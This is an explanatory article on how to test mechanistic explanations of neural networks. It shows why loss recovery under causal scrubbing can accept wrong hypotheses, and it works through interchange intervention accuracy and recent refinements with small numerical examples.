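# Stricter tests than loss recovery for mechanistic explanations of neural networks

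## What loss recovery measures, and which wrong hypotheses it accepts

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain, component by component, how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Its explanations describe the network as if it were a program in which, for example, one part counts opening and closing brackets, another checks the nesting, and a third combines the results. Such an explanation can fit everything a researcher has looked at and still be wrong about what the network does. In a common test, the researcher scrambles everything that should be irrelevant if the explanation is right, then measures the share of the network's performance that survives, called the loss recovered.

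Several kinds of wrong explanation also recover a high share of the loss, so a high share is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers have since worked on stricter tests. Some intervene on both the network and the hypothesised algorithm and compare the results, some turn the explanation into a proof about the network's accuracy, and some use it to predict the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

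### Activations, circuits and ablation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The loss measures how badly they fit, so lower is better. The network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and the intermediate numbers it computes are its activations. After training, the weights are fixed and only the activations vary with the input, so they must contain any information the network computes about it.

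In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. A circuit is a subset of these components, with the connections among them, that does a particular job. A mechanistic hypothesis, also called an explanation, is a claim about how a circuit works. It specifies which parts of the network compute which intermediate quantities, and how the network combines those quantities.

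The basic tool for checking such a claim is ablation, which means overwriting an activation during a run and watching the output. If a component is irrelevant, overwriting it should not make the output worse. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over the dataset. Resampling ablation uses the component's value on another input, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the hypothesis is true.

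*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) argues for resampling, which replaces a component's output with the output it would have had on a different input. A researcher who calls a component irrelevant usually means that it carries no information that bears on the task, but zeroing it tests whether the network could manage without it. The paper gives the example of a network with three modules, trained with random dropouts so that it copes with missing parts. The network normally relies on the first two modules and falls back on the third if the second outputs zero. Zeroing the second module therefore leaves performance intact, and the module looks irrelevant. Resampling its output lowers performance, because the network was using it. A resampled activation keeps all the statistical properties of the component's normal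 output and loses only the connection to the current input.

### Causal scrubbing, step by step

A hypothesis about a whole network permits many resampling ablations at once. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues developed at Redwood Research, is a recursive procedure that performs them all together and produces a single number.

A formal hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computations, a smaller graph of the computations the researcher thinks it performs, and a correspondence that pairs each node of the small graph with a node of the large one. For example, a network might receive three numbers and have internal nodes A, B and C that all feed a node D. The hypothesis might be that A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B whether the second is, and D whether at least one of them is, and that C and the third number don't matter. The first number is greater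 than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one input can replace its activation on the other.

The procedure runs from the output backwards:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset, say (5, 6, 7), and keep its correct label for scoring.
2. At node D the hypothesised value is "yes". Draw any other input with a "yes" at D, say (8, 0, 4).
3. Node A now has to agree with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number exceeds 3. It does, so draw another input where it does, say (9, 1, 2). Node B has to agree with (8, 0, 4) on the second number, which does not exceed 3, so draw something like (2, 3, 6). C takes its activation from an input chosen at random.
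4. Continue down to the raw numbers. A receives the 9 from (9, 1, 2), and its other two numbers come from a random input. B receives the 3 from (2, 3, 6), and again the rest is random.
5. Run the network forward on this patchwork, compare the result with the label of the reference input, and record the loss. Repeat many times and take the average.

In the scrubbed network, pieces of other inputs replace the reference input, and each piece should be equivalent to it under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is accurate, the average loss does not change.

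This prediction is demanding and takes a lot of compute to check, because the recursion visits a node once for every path between that node and the output. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. The prediction also concerns only the network's loss. The procedure does not check whether the network's output matches what the hypothesised algorithm would have produced after the same swap, which is the comparison used to calculate interchange intervention accuracy.

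### The formula, with numbers

To put scrubbed losses on a common scale, Chan and colleagues define

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}} \times 100\%$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the intact network and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs. A scrub that changes nothing scores 100%, and one that leaves the outputs unrelated to the labels scores 0%. Despite the percent sign this isn't a true fraction: it can go below zero or above 100.

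A small experiment illustrates the scale with a hand-written computational graph, for which the correct explanation is known in advance. The graph adds four digits between 0 and 9 in the order ((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3. It makes no errors, so its loss (mean squared error) is 0. The random baseline was 68.2, so the formula reduces to 1 − (scrubbed loss)/68.2. Suppose a hypothesis leaves out the last digit, which is a quarter of the input. Scrubbing replaces that digit with an independent draw, and the mean squared difference between two independent digits is 16.5. The hypothesis therefore still scores 1 − 16.5/68.2, or 76%.

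The designers then scored 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the four digits could enter the sum. The correct order recovered all of the loss. So did the order that swaps x0 and x1, correctly, because those two go into the same addition. For the other orders, the more of the computation a hypothesis got wrong, the higher its scrubbed loss. The score works as intended in this experiment, but the graph had a loss of exactly zero, so no scrub could improve it on any input, and errors in a hypothesis could only raise the average.

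The score depends heavily on which loss is chosen as 0%. Chan and colleagues also studied induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated text by predicting B after A if B followed A earlier. For this study, they set 0% at the loss when the induction heads ran on an unrelated text. That loss was 0.213, compared with 0.160 for the intact network, so the whole scale spans 0.053. The textbook account of how induction heads find their match recovered only 35%, while a looser account that included more paths through the network recovered 89%. The 35% was useful evidence against an explanation that many people had found convincing.

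High scores are harder to interpret. The same team studied a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. They proposed that two attention heads test whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and that another tests whether every opening bracket is closed later. They then refined the hypothesis in stages.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
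|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads test for equal counts, one tests nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The two heads also test that the first bracket opens | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, with the inputs to all three heads spelled out | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| No hypothesis: always guess "26% likely to be balanced" | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

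The guessing row is based on the share of balanced strings in the dataset, which is 26%. Predicting a 26% chance of balance for every string gives a loss of 0.573, which would score 87% on the loss recovery scale. The most complete hypothesis on the list leaves the network with a loss of 1.22, about twice as high, and scores 72%.

The scale is generous because the bracket network is extremely confident. When its answers are paired with the wrong strings, the loss rises to 4.30, and almost anything looks good by comparison. The hypothesis still captures something real, since the scrubbed network's accuracy is 82%, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Scrubbing also preserves the network's confidence, so each mistake adds far more to its loss than it would for a constant guess, which hedges. Recalibrating the scrubbed network's outputs would probably bring its loss below that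 of the constant guess. But the figure of 72% doesn't show how much the hypothesis captures, and Chan and colleagues concede that their scores are "not obviously good or bad, only better or worse relative to others".

### Cancellation

The score uses the loss averaged over inputs, which is a more basic problem than its scale. A wrong hypothesis can lower the loss on some inputs and raise it on others, and if these changes balance, the average hardly moves.

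An example with only four possible inputs shows that loss recovery can accept a wrong hypothesis. The task is exclusive-or, which takes two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The network does this poorly, because it always returns the first bit. The incorrect hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Under this hypothesis the first bit is irrelevant, so scrubbing replaces it with a random bit, and the network's output is then equally likely to be 0 or 1.

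| Input | Correct answer | Network's answer | Loss, intact | Average loss, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The loss changes on every row, but the mean stays the same. This network is no better than chance, and strictly the formula breaks down for it, because shuffled outputs also give 0.5 and the denominator is zero. The same problem occurs in a network that does beat chance. Its inputs are lists of digits whose last entry is either −1 or +1, and its task is to add up all the entries. The network computes the sum but mistakenly adds 2, so its mean absolute error is 2, against 6 for the random baseline. The wrong hypothesis is that the network ignores the last entry. Scrubbing redraws that entry. Half the time the new value equals the old one and the error remains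 2. In a quarter of cases a −1 replaces a +1, which cancels the extra 2, and the error is 0. In the remaining quarter a +1 replaces a −1 and the error is 4. The average is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though the network does use the last entry.

Both networks make errors, so a wrong hypothesis can offset higher loss on some inputs with lower loss on others. A good score should therefore count for less when the network performs worse on the task.

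Effects can also cancel between components inside the network. Chan and colleagues describe an induction head that adds 10 to the network's score for the right answer, an inhibitory head that subtracts 3, and other components that add 3 back. A hypothesis that includes only the induction head correctly predicts the total of 10 but leaves out the inhibitory head and the components that offset it. Chan and colleagues didn't expect such exact coincidences to be common, especially on the training data, because training tends to remove components that only do harm. But they noted that a researcher could reach such a match without luck by adding helpful components to the hypothesis only until the score reaches its target.

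Something similar happened in the bracket experiments. One version of the hypothesis specified what the nesting head receives at each position in the string, and recovered 77% of the loss. Splitting the signal at each position into two separately sampled terms raised the score to 81%, and four terms raised it to 84%, even though making a hypothesis more specific should lower its score or leave it unchanged. The nesting head reacts to a sign of imbalance at any single position, and the scrubbed inputs contained stray signs of imbalance. Sampling the terms separately diluted those signs, so one distortion partly offset another. The team did not accept the improvement as legitimate.

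### Under-specified hypotheses

Two functions are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and intensionally equivalent if they also compute it by the same steps. Quicksort and mergesort are only extensionally equivalent, since both return a sorted list but use different steps. Causal scrubbing does not distinguish between extensionally equivalent functions, so if a node of the hypothesis stands for "this part of the network sorts the list", any sorting algorithm passes.

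Loss recovery can accept a hypothesis that gets a graph's output right but its method wrong. In one example, a graph takes two numbers between 1 and 9 and checks whether 1/x0 < 1/x1, while the hypothesis is that it checks whether x0 > x1. The two checks always agree for positive numbers, so the scrubbed loss is 0 and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. The hypothesis is true as a claim about what the graph computes overall. Most readers would take it as a claim about how the graph computes it, which is false because the graph takes two reciprocals and the hypothesis contains none. The score is the same whichever claim is meant.

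In the extreme case, a hypothesis can have a single node, paired with the entire network, whose content is "this outputs the right label". This hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss for the bracket classifier but explains nothing.

The remedy is to break the hypothesis into more nodes. If someone writes quicksort out as separate steps and pairs each step with a part of the network, a network that runs mergesort will fail the test. But every extra node adds swaps, which give small errors more chances to show. For the bracket classifier, the refinements that spelled out the heads' inputs lowered the score from 93% to 72%. A vague hypothesis can therefore outscore a specific one that is mostly right, so comparing scores only makes sense between hypotheses of similar detail. Chan and colleagues offered no measure of specificity.

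### Wrong intermediate variables

A hypothesis can be detailed and give the right output on every input, yet still credit the network with a quantity that it does not compute. The first bracket hypothesis did this. Its algorithm is correct, because a string is balanced exactly when it has equal counts of opening and closing brackets and they are correctly nested. But the two heads that were supposed to test for equal counts respond to equal counts only in strings that start with an opening bracket. This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss, and the corrected version recovered 93%.

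The correction is clearly an improvement when the two hypotheses are compared, but Chan and colleagues remark that the 88% alone would not have made it clear that anything needed correcting. The two quantities agree on most strings, so swapping activations according to the wrong one usually does little damage. This failure is more worrying than the hand-made cases of cancellation because correlated features are very common in real data. In another of their experiments, the hypothesis that a certain first-layer head feeds the count to the two later heads recovered 88%. When they replaced that head's contribution with its output on a random input, as if it fed them nothing useful, the score fell only to 84%.

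In the most extreme example, the hypothesis credits the network with answers it could not compute. The task is to guess the last bit of a hash that the network cannot calculate. On half the inputs, called easy, a right answer scores 2 points and a wrong one −1. On the other half, called hard, the scores are 10 and −20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The network guesses on easy inputs and answers "I don't know" on hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points. The hypothesis claims that it gives the correct bit on hard inputs. Scrubbing may then replace a hard input with any input that has the same hypothesised output, and half of those are easy inputs on which the network guessed the bit that the hard input needs. The scrubbed network therefore answers half the hard questions, all of them correctly, and its average is about 2.6 points, ten times that of the real network. The improvement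 comes from the hypothesis, which selects swaps that supply correct answers. A result so far above 100% would look suspicious, but a smaller effect of the same kind could go unnoticed and make up for a mechanism that the hypothesis leaves out.

### Distribution-bound hypotheses

Causal scrubbing only swaps in activations from the dataset, so a hypothesis that matches the network only on that dataset will pass, however much we resample. In the reciprocal example, the descriptions x0 > x1 and 1/x0 < 1/x1 differ only in method on the digits from 1 to 9, but they can give different answers if negative numbers are allowed. For x0 = 2 and x1 = −3, x0 > x1 is true, while 1/x0 < 1/x1 is false because 1/2 is greater than −1/3.

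The bracket classifier's training data included adversarial strings that had fooled other networks. The classifier struggled with them, so Chan and colleagues left them out and tested their hypothesis on random strings, where the network is right 99.99% of the time. They note that the adversarial strings might need a subtly different explanation. Leaving them out was a reasonable simplification, but the 93% doesn't measure how well the hypothesis explains the network's behavior on inputs it gets wrong, which are often the ones people want explained.

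Loss recovery can accept wrong hypotheses about rare inputs, even when those inputs are in the dataset. If only one input has the property that the hypothesis singles out, the test can only swap that input with itself, so it passes whether or not the hypothesis is right about that input.

### Why average the loss, and what could replace the average

There is still a case for averaging when the question is why a network achieves a low loss on some data. The average loss is then the thing to be explained, and a stricter test would penalise explanations for omitting details irrelevant to that question. Networks also contain a lot of noise. A randomly initialised network does nothing interesting, yet a test based on reproducing its exact outputs would require explaining every random detail of its weights.

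A toy network from the same 2022 work makes the point in algebra. The task is to compute $ax_1^2 + bx_2^2$ from two independent variables with mean zero and variance one, but the network has a single neuron and computes

$$(cx_1 + dx_2)^2 + e = c^2x_1^2 + d^2x_2^2 + 2cd\,x_1x_2 + e.$$

The first two terms are the useful ones. The term $2cd\,x_1x_2$ is interference, which arises because one neuron represents two variables. A hypothesis that treats the first two terms as useful and the interference as noise seems entirely right. Scrubbing replaces each example's interference with that of another example. This changes individual outputs but not the average loss, so the hypothesis passes. A test that compares exact outputs would give it a lower score.

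The same toy network also shows how the averaged loss can mislead. The interference can be written as two equal halves, $cd\,x_1x_2 + cd\,x_1x_2$, without changing the function. If the scrub draws each half from a different input, their errors are independent and partly cancel, so the interference adds $2c^2d^2$ to the expected loss instead of $4c^2d^2$. The scrubbed network then has a lower expected loss than the real one, and this reduction can hide the loss added by a hypothesis that ignores an important mechanism.

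Researchers have proposed several replacements for loss recovery. The simplest is to average the absolute change in loss on each example, so that gains and losses don't offset each other. This gives 0.5 in the exclusive-or table, where the averaged loss showed no difference, and 1 in the sum with the offset. It detects cancellation between inputs, but it misses cancellation within a single example, as in the induction head with its inhibitor.

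Another proposal is to drop the labels and compare the scrubbed network's outputs directly with the original's, for instance by the divergence between their probability distributions. This also detects when a scrub changes the answer without changing the loss. But it still misses components that offset each other within an example, and it again requires the hypothesis to explain noise.

The most ambitious repair replaces the random choice of swaps with the worst permitted one. If a hypothesis is true, every swap it allows should be harmless, so let an adversary choose. In the version that Chan and colleagues sketch, the adversary adds further detail to the hypothesis, which forbids some of the swaps, and the hypothesis fails if any addition changes the measured loss considerably. They argue that this deals with all three of their hand-made counterexamples: the ignored inhibitor, the split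 noise and the smuggled hash bits. It would also have settled the puzzle in the bracket experiments, since an adversary could insist on sampling the separated terms together, and the inflated 84% would drop back to 77%. (Compact proofs of model performance use a worst case too, but over what the explanation leaves out.)

Using an adversary also has drawbacks. A maximum is noisier than an average and less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is. In 2022 there was no good way to handle an adversary that redraws the network's graph in a form incompatible with the original hypothesis. The team suspected that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation. These repairs all reuse the same dataset and nodes, so an under-specified hypothesis still passes until someone makes it more specific, and one that holds only on the original distribution passes until someone tests it on new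 data.

### Loss-type scores in 2025 and 2026

Causal scrubbing is four years old, and researchers cite it more often than they meet its standard. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists it with interchange interventions as one of two popular ways to validate a causal claim about a circuit. It also reports that circuits typically account for 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Variance explained and loss recovered are different measures, but the 20–40% left unexplained is large enough to include most of the errors described above.

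Much current work uses gentler ablations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained with most weights at zero, so that their circuits would be small enough to read, and validates those circuits by mean ablation. The researchers took inspiration from causal scrubbing and admit that their circuits are not fully faithful by its standards, though they consider this tolerable. In early experiments, even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They also tried activation patching, which copies activations in from another run, but found that it made good scores much easier to get and produced circuits that were unsatisfying on inspection. Because scores depend so much on the choice of ablation, a score means very little unless the ablation is reported with it.

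Some papers have also changed the formula. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026), which studies circuits that determine how useful a training example is, uses a variant of the Circuit Performance Ratio, a recovery score of the same family. The standard ratio is used to find components that restore performance, while the variant takes absolute values so that harmful effects count too. The paper then uses zero ablation, the method that the 2022 argument was directed against, to test whether its circuits are necessary.

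*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) distinguishes recovery claims from claims that a network implements some higher-level model. For a recovery claim, the researcher intervenes on the network itself, measures an effect, and reports an average over a population of such interventions. The choice of population therefore partly determines the result, which is a more general form of the problem that the choice of dataset affects the result.

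The most direct recent challenge is *Are We Recovering Mechanisms* (2026). It compares pairs of circuits of the same size and tests whether the one that better reproduces the network's behaviour gets the higher faithfulness score. Sometimes the worse circuit scores higher. The circuits in the basic demonstration did not come from a search algorithm, so the fault lies in the evaluation. Replacing every signal outside a circuit with zeros, means or activations from another input changes the conditions in which the circuit runs. A circuit that works well in the intact network can therefore do badly in the altered one. Resampling was meant to keep those conditions normal, but it does so only for each component individually and does not preserve the correlations between components.

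## Interchange intervention accuracy with a fixed alignment

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of cases in which the network and the hypothesised algorithm give the same output after a researcher makes the same change inside both. The algorithm must therefore produce an output for each change. Loss recovery does not require this, because it scores the altered network against the correct labels.

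To make a change inside an algorithm, the researcher first writes the algorithm as a causal model, which lists the variables, the values each can take, and a rule that computes each variable from the others. A neural network already has this form, with activations as its variables. An alignment map then matches each variable of the algorithm to the activations that stand for it. In the basic version of the test, the researcher fixes this map in advance, though many studies search for it by training.

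### One intervention, step by step

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the test with a puzzle about shapes. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches, whether the second pair matches, and whether those two results are equal. The paper uses a small network with weights hand-picked to implement this algorithm. Four of the eight neurons in its first hidden layer represent whether the first pair matches, and the other four represent whether the second pair does.

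An interchange intervention needs two inputs, called the base and the source:

1. The base is (triangle, triangle) and (triangle, square). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False.
2. The source is (square, triangle) and (triangle, triangle). Now only the second pair matches, and the answer is again False.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but set "the first pair matches" to its value on the source, which is false. Neither pair now counts as matching, so the algorithm answers True.
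4. Run the network on the source and record the four neurons that stand for the first result. Run it on the base with those four neurons overwritten by the recorded values.
5. Compare the answers. This network also answers True.

Neither input gives True when the network runs normally. A network without these two intermediate results could match the algorithm's output here only by chance.

### Causal abstraction and the IIA formula

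Write $\text{Int}(M, b, s, V)$ for the output of a model $M$ that runs on base $b$ while its variables $V$ keep the values they take on source $s$. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call an algorithm $H$ a causal abstraction of a network $L$ if, for every pair of inputs,

$$\text{Int}(H, b, s, X) = \kappa\big(\text{Int}(L, b, s, \Pi(X))\big).$$

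Here $X$ is a variable of the algorithm, $\Pi(X)$ is the set of activations aligned with it, and $\kappa$ converts the network's raw output into an answer, usually by picking the class with the highest score. If the algorithm has several intermediate variables, the equation must hold for each.

This condition is all or nothing, so the same paper defines a graded version:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbb{1}\Big[\text{Int}(H, b, s, X) = \kappa\big(\text{Int}(L, b, s, \Pi(X))\big)\Big]$$

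$N$ is the number of possible inputs, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two sides are equal and 0 otherwise. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is just the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Only pairs of different inputs make IIA a stricter test than measuring that agreement.

### A network that is always right and scores 81.25%

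Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The task is logical AND: the answer is True only if both inputs are True. With 1 for True and 0 for False, the network has two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.50x_2,$$

and answers True if $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ is above zero. It is right on all four inputs.

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ | Answer |
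|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| False, True | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| False, False | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

The hypothesis is that $h_1$ stands for the first input, $h_2$ stands for the second, and the network combines them with AND. The four input combinations make 16 ordered pairs, and swapping either variable in each pair gives 32 interventions. The network and the hypothesized algorithm agree on 26 of them, or 81.25%.

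One of the six failures has (False, True) as the base and (True, False) as the source, and swaps the first variable. In the algorithm, the first variable becomes True and the second stays True, so the output is True. In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.45 and $h_2$ stays at 0.50. The sum is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, so the network outputs False. The mirror-image swap of $h_2$ also gives −0.05. In the other four failures, the sum is exactly zero, which counts as False.

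The weights show that $h_1$ is not simply a record of the first input, contrary to the hypothesis. Each hidden neuron mostly follows one input but takes a contribution of 0.05 from the other. Without these contributions, (True, True) would also give −0.05, and the network would get it wrong.

If $h_1$ carries the first input and nothing else, its values on (True, False) and (True, True) should be interchangeable. They aren't, and this counts against the hypothesis even though no input ever produces 0.45 and 0.50 together. The absence of such an input is a stronger objection in large networks, where an unusual combination of activations may disrupt later layers for reasons that have little to do with the hypothesis.

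The score of 81.25% also overstates the support for the hypothesis. The algorithm outputs True for only 8 of the 32 interventions, so a network that always output False would score 75%. The network tested outputs True only twice, both times when (True, True) is swapped with itself. It outputs False for every swap between two different inputs that should give True.

Causal scrubbing would also detect this error, because the network makes no mistakes that could offset the new ones. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the scrubbed network has an average loss of 3/16, compared with 6/16 for shuffled outputs, so the hypothesis recovers 50% of the loss.

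Geiger and colleagues then use a failed intervention as a training example. A single weight update raises the IIA to 100% and leaves the four ordinary answers unchanged. The sum that was −0.05 is now about 0.13. Because this training fits the network to the hypothesis, the 100% applies only to the updated network.

### When the algorithm is right and the alignment is wrong

A fixed alignment can also fail a correct algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* describes another network for AND, in which the two hidden neurons hold the inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees:

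$$y_1 = 0.94x_1 + 0.34x_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2.$$

The last step undoes the rotation, adds the two recovered inputs and checks whether the sum is 2. This network does represent both inputs separately and combine them. But suppose the researcher aligns the first input with $y_1$ and the second with $y_2$, then runs the network on (False, True) with $y_1$ replaced by its value from the run on (True, False). The recovered sum is 1.77 instead of 2, so the network outputs False where the algorithm outputs True.

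The same swap would have worked in the rotated coordinates. A low IIA can therefore mean that the algorithm is wrong, the alignment is wrong, or both, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

### Why cancellation between inputs no longer helps

IIA uses neither labels nor a loss, so a wrong hypothesis can't benefit from the network's mistakes, as one did with loss recovery. Each comparison contributes 0 or 1, so agreement on one pair can't cancel a disagreement on another.

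The exclusive-or network always returned the first bit. The wrong hypothesis, that it returned the second bit, left the average loss unchanged, but its IIA is only 50%, whichever activations the researcher aligns with the second bit. If those activations encode the first bit, the network returns the source's first bit while the algorithm returns the source's second, and these agree half the time. If the activations don't affect the output, the network returns the base's first bit, which also agrees with the algorithm's output half the time.

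The network that added 2 to its sum also does poorly under the hypothesis that it ignores the last entry. An algorithm that ignores this entry gives the same answer whether the entry is −1 or +1, while the network's answers differ by 2, so the two can agree on at most half of the inputs even before any swap. The hypothesis that covertly includes the hash bits fails on every hard input, because the algorithm outputs a bit and the network outputs "I don't know".

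IIA can still miss cancellation within a single run. The earlier hypothesis names only an induction head and leaves out an inhibitory head and the components that offset it. IIA swaps only the activations that the hypothesis names, while the rest of the network still runs on the base input. If the unnamed components offset each other on every input, all the comparisons agree.

Unnamed components do matter when they carry a second copy of a named variable. After the swap, this copy still holds the value from the base input, and if it affects the answer, the network's output will differ from the hypothesis's prediction on some pairs. Causal scrubbing is a more direct test of what the hypothesis leaves out, because it resamples those parts.

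### Under-specified hypotheses

A hypothesis that treats the whole network as one step from input to output has no intermediate variables to swap, so it passes if it predicts the right outputs. Adding a variable that only holds the final answer doesn't make the hypothesis more informative.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. One of their candidate algorithms, which they call the trivial model, has a single variable that holds the complete sum. It scored 100% at all twelve layers, including early ones where the network had not yet added anything. The swapped part of the network was large enough to carry everything about the input that affected the answer, so copying it from the source made the network give the source's answer.

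As with causal scrubbing, the remedy is to specify more of the steps. Candidates that differed in which two of the three numbers they added first compute the same function but received different scores. In the middle layers, the candidate that started with the first two numbers fit better than the other two, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when it processes the second number it has access to the first but not the third.

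IIA shows what information an activation carries, but not how the activation encodes it or which calculations the graph performs. In the earlier example, the graph checks whether 1/x0 < 1/x1, and the hypothesis is that it checks whether x0 > x1. If the hypothesis also has a variable for x0, it can be aligned with the activation that holds 1/x0. For positive digits, copying the source's 1/x0 into the graph then has the same effect on the answer as copying the source's x0 into the hypothesis. The graph and the hypothesis therefore agree under every intervention, and the IIA is 100%.

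*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) proposes a stricter definition that may help with other cases of under-specification. Existing definitions mostly compare the network's and the algorithm's answers to queries such as "what is the output after this intervention?" The paper's mechanism-level definition also requires each rule of the algorithm to correspond to a definite piece of the network's computation. The paper proves conditions under which this holds, but it is not yet known how many of the abstractions researchers propose would satisfy the definition.

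### Wrong intermediate variables

IIA is most useful when a hypothesis names a quantity that usually, but not always, matches the one the network uses. A pair in which the two quantities differ can show which one the network uses. For example, the first bracket hypothesis missed that the two counting heads also depend on whether the string starts with an opening bracket.

Suppose the base is the balanced string () and the source is )()(. Both have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so under the original hypothesis the answer remains "balanced" after the swap. If the corrected account is right, the two heads react to the source as they would to unequal counts, and the network should answer "unbalanced". Unlike a loss recovery score, a failed interchange intervention provides a specific pair of inputs to examine.

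But the researcher has to test such a pair. The base must be balanced, because otherwise the nesting test can make the answer "unbalanced" regardless of the count. The source must have equal counts and start with a closing bracket. If such pairs are rare in a random sample, the hypothesis can still get a high IIA. If two variables take the same values on every tested input, no interchange intervention on those inputs can distinguish them.

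### Inputs outside the tested pairs

Interchange interventions put the network into states that no ordinary input produces, such as 0.45 and 0.50 together in the AND network, so they test more than a check of ordinary outputs does. But every value they swap in comes from a tested input, and the definition in *Causal Abstraction* assigns no meaning to activation values that none of those inputs produce.

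The reciprocal hypothesis can therefore score 100% on every pair of positive digits, with no warning that it fails on negative numbers.

Researchers also often keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly. As with the bracket classifier, the score then doesn't show whether the hypothesis explains the network's errors.

### What a score below 100% means

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a hypothesis is mostly right when 70% of interventions succeed, or whether it could be completely misleading. The percentage alone is not enough to tell, because the same 70% could come from scattered noise or from a hypothesis that holds perfectly on one kind of input and not at all on another. Earlier work looked for the largest set of inputs on which a hypothesis held without exception, but a single failed intervention was enough to break up a set.

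They propose letting different algorithms describe different inputs. For example, a combined model might describe the network as adding the first two numbers first when the first number is at most 3, adding the last two first when it is between 4 and 6, and adding all three at once when it is above 6. (This is an illustration, not a finding about GPT-2.) Each input activates the variables of one algorithm and leaves the others empty.

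To build such a model, they run the interchange interventions for every pair of inputs and every candidate algorithm. A greedy search then assigns each algorithm as many inputs as it can while keeping that algorithm's IIA above a chosen threshold. Inputs that no algorithm can explain go to the trivial model, which always passes. The strength of the combined model is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model, so an empty hypothesis with a perfect score will have low strength.

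In the addition task, they applied this to layer 7, where the network seemed to be partway between holding separate numbers and holding their sum. At thresholds of 90% and above, combined models covered more inputs than any single algorithm. They did the same for a network that evaluated logical expressions and had only 64 possible inputs. At a threshold of 100%, one combination covered 88% of the inputs, while its components on their own covered less than half. At 80%, combining algorithms had no advantage because every algorithm already covered all the inputs.

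More algorithms also mean more freedom to fit the results. The search returns lists of inputs, with no explanation of why the network would treat the inputs in each list alike. A researcher who wants to use the combined model on a new input needs a rule for choosing the algorithm.

### Finding the inputs on which a hypothesis holds

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for such a rule in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They keep the inputs that the network answers correctly and choose an alignment. They then run the swap in both directions for each pair of inputs, and link the two inputs in a graph if both results agree with the algorithm.

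The hypothesis holds exactly on any set of inputs that are all linked to each other. Finding the largest such set is computationally hard, so they search greedily for large sets in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. They then train a classifier to predict from an input's features whether it belongs to the set. If the classifier predicts membership accurately on unseen inputs, the set is more than an accident of the sample.

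They demonstrate the method on a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute (A and B) or C. They deliberately began with a crude hypothesis, that a certain activation holds the final answer, and a trained alignment gave it an IIA of about 78%. The graph split the inputs by whether A and B were both true. The answer is always True if they are and equals C otherwise. The activation seemed to carry only C, which can look like the final answer within either group.

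The arithmetic supports this reading. If A, B and C are each true half the time, an activation that carried only C would agree with the crude hypothesis on 13/16 of random pairs, or 81%. So a wrong intermediate variable can score close to 80% even without noise. Repeating the procedure led Li and colleagues to add a variable for "A and B", and then one for A. They conclude that the network uses the formula as written, rather than the equivalent (A or C) and (B or C).

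Their second experiment used a fixed alignment in a larger model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The model read ten short statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the position of the right statement in the list. They swapped the whole layer 15 activation vector at the end of the question.

Only 24% of the input pairs were linked, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one, and badly for the six in between. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by inspecting the positions one at a time. A classifier that used only the position selected inputs with an IIA of 90%. One that used features extracted from the model's activations selected inputs with an IIA of 98%, so position alone doesn't determine where the hypothesis holds.

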